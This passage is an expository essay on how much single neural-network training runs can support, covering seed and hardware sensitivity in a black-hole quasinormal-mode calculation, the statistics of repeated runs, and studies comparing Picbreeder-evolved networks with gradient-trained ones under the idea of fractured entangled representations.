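Smaller steps make the outcome more predictable, but in most of Ly and Gong's tests they also made training less effective. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports a related pattern in a small ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. Over a range of step sizes, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. Above that range, it varied erratically with both the step size and the starting weights.

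### The damping rate of a black hole

A classifier's accuracy averages results over thousands of images, so changes on individual images mostly cancel. When someone reads a single number off a network, there is no averaging to cancel a change in it.

A disturbed black hole rings like a struck bell, with frequencies and damping rates that depend on its mass and spin. *Kerr Quasinormal Modes without Variable Separation* (Ferrer-Sánchez, Doneva and colleagues, 2026) computes these with neural networks. The network represents the disturbance, and training adjusts its weights, the frequency and the damping rate together until they satisfy the physical equation. Other methods give very accurate values to check the results against.

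They repeated some runs with the same random seeds on different processors. For one mode of a black hole spinning at 99.98% of the maximum rate, their smallest network, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, gave damping rates off by +0.997%, +0.93% and −0.07% on three processors. For the two larger networks, differences between processors stayed below 0.1%, although not every mode was repeated.

Near the maximum spin, the loss barely changes as the damping rate varies, so a rounding error can move the stopping point far. Each calculation also starts from the result at the previous, slightly lower spin, which carries the shift forward. Ferrer-Sánchez and colleagues had already added a step that solves an equation for the frequency and damping instead of using the values at which training stopped. The 1% spread remained even with that step, but someone with only the third processor would have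 thought the small network was accurate to 0.07%.

### What one run can support

A claim about learned structure still holds despite these results if it is true of nearly all runs of a training recipe. One example is the claim that a recipe gives about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another is Li and colleagues' theorem on feature averaging, which covers nearly all random starting weights, so flipping one bit almost always gives starting weights that the theorem also covers. A claim based on one run, such as which neuron detects a certain shape or how the network labels a borderline picture, remains true of that stored network but may be false of a network trained from starting weights that differ by one bit.

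Repeated runs can turn the second sort of claim into the first. If a structure appears in the only run examined, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of runs that contain it is just 5%. That limit rises to 74% if the structure appears in all of 10 runs, and to 95% if it appears in all of 59. These limits require the runs to be independent draws from the recipe, though the one-bit results suggest that on hard enough tasks even tiny changes at the start produce nearly the full variety among runs.

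Researchers who look for mechanisms inside language models seldom make this check. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how training produces a model's structures, notes that when someone finds a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small, we usually don't know whether it exists in a copy trained from another seed. It cites a finding that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses are in different layers depending on the seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models are released without copies trained from other seeds, but suggests starting with the Pythia and OLMo 2 families.

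Researchers also use a random seed when they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on the same activity from different seeds can learn substantially different features, but the features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity. A feature that appears with only one seed may therefore reflect the autoencoder's seed rather than the model.

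Averaging is another way to isolate what the runs share. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of 20 networks, two averages disagreed on 2.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. Averaging removes most of the differences between runs, so the averaged predictions reflect the training recipe much more closely than a single network's predictions do.

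## Two networks that draw the same picture with different insides

Two networks can give the same answers everywhere and still compute them in different ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that draw nearly identical pictures. One network in each pair was evolved with human help, and the other was trained by gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the evolved networks were well organised inside while the trained ones were a patchwork, and conjectured that large AI models may be a patchwork too.

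### Networks that people bred

Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y, the distance from the centre, and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness, so running the network at every pixel draws a picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every position, so a second picture, a map of those values, can show everything the neuron does.

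The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents of the next generation. An algorithm called NEAT started with small networks and made offspring by changing weights at random, adding neurons and connections, and sometimes combining two parents. Visitors could continue from each other's published pictures and didn't have to aim for a particular result. Kumar and colleagues studied a skull, a butterfly and an apple that visitors had found on the site.

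NEAT produces irregular wiring, which is hard to train. Kumar and colleagues gave the original wiring of the skull network random weights and trained it to redraw the skull, but all three attempts got stuck. So they converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. Where a connection jumped from layer 2 to layer 7, for example, they added neurons that copy the value through the layers between.

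They then gave this layered architecture new random weights, allowed every connection between neighbouring layers, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the evolved picture. They call the method stochastic gradient descent, but each step used all 65,536 pixels, so there was no sampling noise.

The evolved weights are one possible setting for this architecture, and they reproduce the target exactly, so they achieve the minimum loss of zero. The trained networks came close enough to zero loss that their pictures look the same.

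### Neuron maps and weight sweeps

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network has only 24 distinct neuron maps, because many of its neurons pass on copies of earlier maps. Some maps correspond to the overall shape of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found no symmetry before the output layer, and many maps contained fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

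Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and released the full set so that others could check the choice.

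A function of one number shows how two networks can agree on every input and still respond differently to such changes. Let

A(x) = ReLU(|x| − 1)

B(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

where A computes |x| in an earlier layer. Both functions are zero between −1 and 1 and rise equally on either side, so A(x) = B(x) for every x. If the 1 in A becomes 1.5, both sides move outwards together. If the first 1 in B becomes 1.5, only the right side moves, and the symmetry is gone.

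Network B is fractured because it encodes one regularity in two unconnected places. A network is entangled if one part affects features that should vary separately. In the trained apple network, for example, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. A *fractured entangled representation* has both faults. In a *unified factored representation*, the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and it controls each feature separately.

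These terms describe internal organisation, whereas a false structure gives wrong outputs on new inputs. The trained skull network gives no wrong outputs at the pixels used in the comparison. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference as one between observation and intervention, since two representations can produce the same outputs and still behave differently when someone changes a part.

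### Could the order be hidden?

A layer's information might be organised across certain combinations of neurons even if each neuron looks messy on its own. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing the trained skull network's maps along its principal components, the combinations that account for most of the variation in each layer. The maps looked slightly more organised, but far less so than the evolved network's. Changing weights in random combinations also produced meaningless distortions in the trained network and orderly changes in the evolved one.

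No change of basis could make every map in a layer symmetric. The original neurons are weighted sums of the maps in any new basis, and a weighted sum of symmetric maps is symmetric, so the original neurons would have to be symmetric too, which they aren't. There could still be a basis in which some maps are symmetric and the rest are not. The eyes and mouth could also have separate controls in some unusual basis that random combinations would probably miss.

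### Path, target and wiring

The evidence covers three pictures. For each one, the published maps show two trained networks, one with the evolved network's mixture of activation functions and one with ReLU alone. The ReLU networks were disorganised as well. Other researchers have since found similar disorder in their own training runs, so a single unlucky seed doesn't explain it. The larger difficulty is that the evolved and trained networks differ in several ways at once.

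The two networks have very different histories. Symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery explains much of the result. Gradient descent, by contrast, had to produce the whole skull from the start.

Selection on Picbreeder also favoured networks whose pictures stayed coherent when their weights changed, which is the property the weight sweeps measure. Picbreeder made new pictures partly by changing weights, and visitors kept the ones they liked. A network whose picture became incoherent under most changes would have had few attractive offspring. Training a network to match a single fixed picture did not reward this property.

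The targets weren't neutral either, since each was a picture that an evolved network already drew. The layered architecture used for each picture was the smallest that could hold that evolved network, and much of its depth exists only to copy values forward. A network that starts with random weights has to learn to copy values through those layers or find another use for them, so some of the disorder may come from training in an architecture built around another network's solution.

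Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that separates two of these factors. Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing among the images. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that searching without a target matters more than using NEAT, though a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one. Training a network by gradient descent on each of the skull's ancestors in turn would show whether the order of the pictures is enough.

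A new set of evolved networks would also help. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents choosing the pictures, but it aimed to recreate the original site's conditions, not necessarily the quality of the networks' representations.

### Orderly insides from gradient descent

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same three pictures and found that wiring matters. They kept the converted network's weights of 0 and 1, which mark missing connections and copied values, and set the others randomly. Training with Adam then gave partly organised maps, many of them symmetric. Kumar and colleagues' attempts got stuck on nearly the same wiring, and Do and colleagues also report that training never reached the evolved solution.

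They got similar order by starting with a fully connected network, removing neurons whose maps resembled those of other neurons in the same layer, and retraining what was left. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three other pruning methods left about as many weights but didn't produce comparable order. For the skull, the order also depended on depth, appearing with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. That change is so abrupt that the experiment should be repeated over many seeds.

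Do and colleagues replaced visual judgement with a score. They added 0.5 to each nonzero weight in turn and had a vision-language model judge the new picture. The score is the share of weights that pass. Networks from the other pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures, and those from Do and colleagues' own method scored between 0.05 and 0.28, depending on the picture and the optimiser. The highest scores, 0.57 to 0.86, appear to belong to the evolved originals.

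The ranking agrees with what people see in the maps, but it is unclear what the score measures. The main text describes a judge that decides whether the picture still shows, say, a skull, while the prompt in the appendix asks whether the change altered the picture's meaning. An unchanged picture would get opposite answers to these two questions. Adding 0.5 also changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one, so the score depends on the size of the weights as well as their organisation.

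Do and colleagues also offer a theory based on volume, arguing that organised solutions make up a shrinking share of all good fits as a network gets wider, and that the share approaches one at the best width and depth. The second claim doesn't follow, because they prove only an upper limit on the share, and for a task with three parts that limit is 0.0026 in their table. Their simulations support the first claim better. On a small task of combining three stripe patterns, with ten runs for each network size, training found organised solutions most often at a width of 6 and less often in wider networks.

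Changing the loss can have a similar effect. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, trained a network on the butterfly and again found irregular maps. They then added a small second network that compresses each neuron's map to two numbers and reconstructs the map from them. The loss penalizes the main network for any reconstruction error. They rescaled the maps first so that the main network couldn't avoid the penalty by weakening its activity.

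With the penalty, the maps became more regular and more often symmetric, though not with every seed, and the network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Kumar and colleagues had doubted that ordinary gradient descent could reach such organisation. But the penalty directly rewards regular maps, so their regularity is weak evidence that the network is better organised in any deeper sense.

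Sheppard and colleagues therefore tested whether the penalty also helps a network generalise. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a standard grokking task. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the most effective version of the penalty, which acts on attention weights, cut this to 8,000.

In runs without weight decay, the penalty reduced the median time to generalise from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the penalty did not generalise within 4 million steps. Some of that gain could come from avoiding softmax collapse, but compression alone also seems to help. In another version, using a small network that kept its random starting weights reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 in runs with weight decay.

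In these experiments, changing the wiring, pruning, optimiser or loss changes the network's insides but leaves the picture much the same. So only some networks that draw this skull encode its symmetry once. Any general claim that they do must specify the procedure that produced the weights, including the architecture and any penalty.

### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured entangled representations may harm large models' ability to generalise, create and keep learning. Part of their evidence is that models perform unevenly on similar tasks. The language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. An image generator released in 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They infer that the models had separate procedures for what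 should be a single skill.

Such failures are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it. A model might use the same procedure for adding pencils and chickens but sometimes feed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the model had unified its arithmetic or that more training had hidden the fracture. If both good and bad behaviour are compatible with a fractured model, we can't test the hypothesis by looking at behaviour alone.

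Studies of models' internals give more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which found that the network tracked the board with many narrow rules for particular squares. Sheppard and colleagues point to regular structures found inside language models for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little, and say that the field needs better measures.

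Results from a network trained on one picture may also not carry over to language models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing by reusing the left half to make the right if it has enough weights to store both. But a language model has to do addition in many contexts, and using a shared procedure would leave more of its weights for other things. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it develops a unified representation of symmetry.

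Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple together, and its insides stayed disorganised even after pruning. This is weak evidence against the hope that more data will be enough to organise a network, because the three pictures share little that the network could reuse. Training on many different skulls would be a fairer test.
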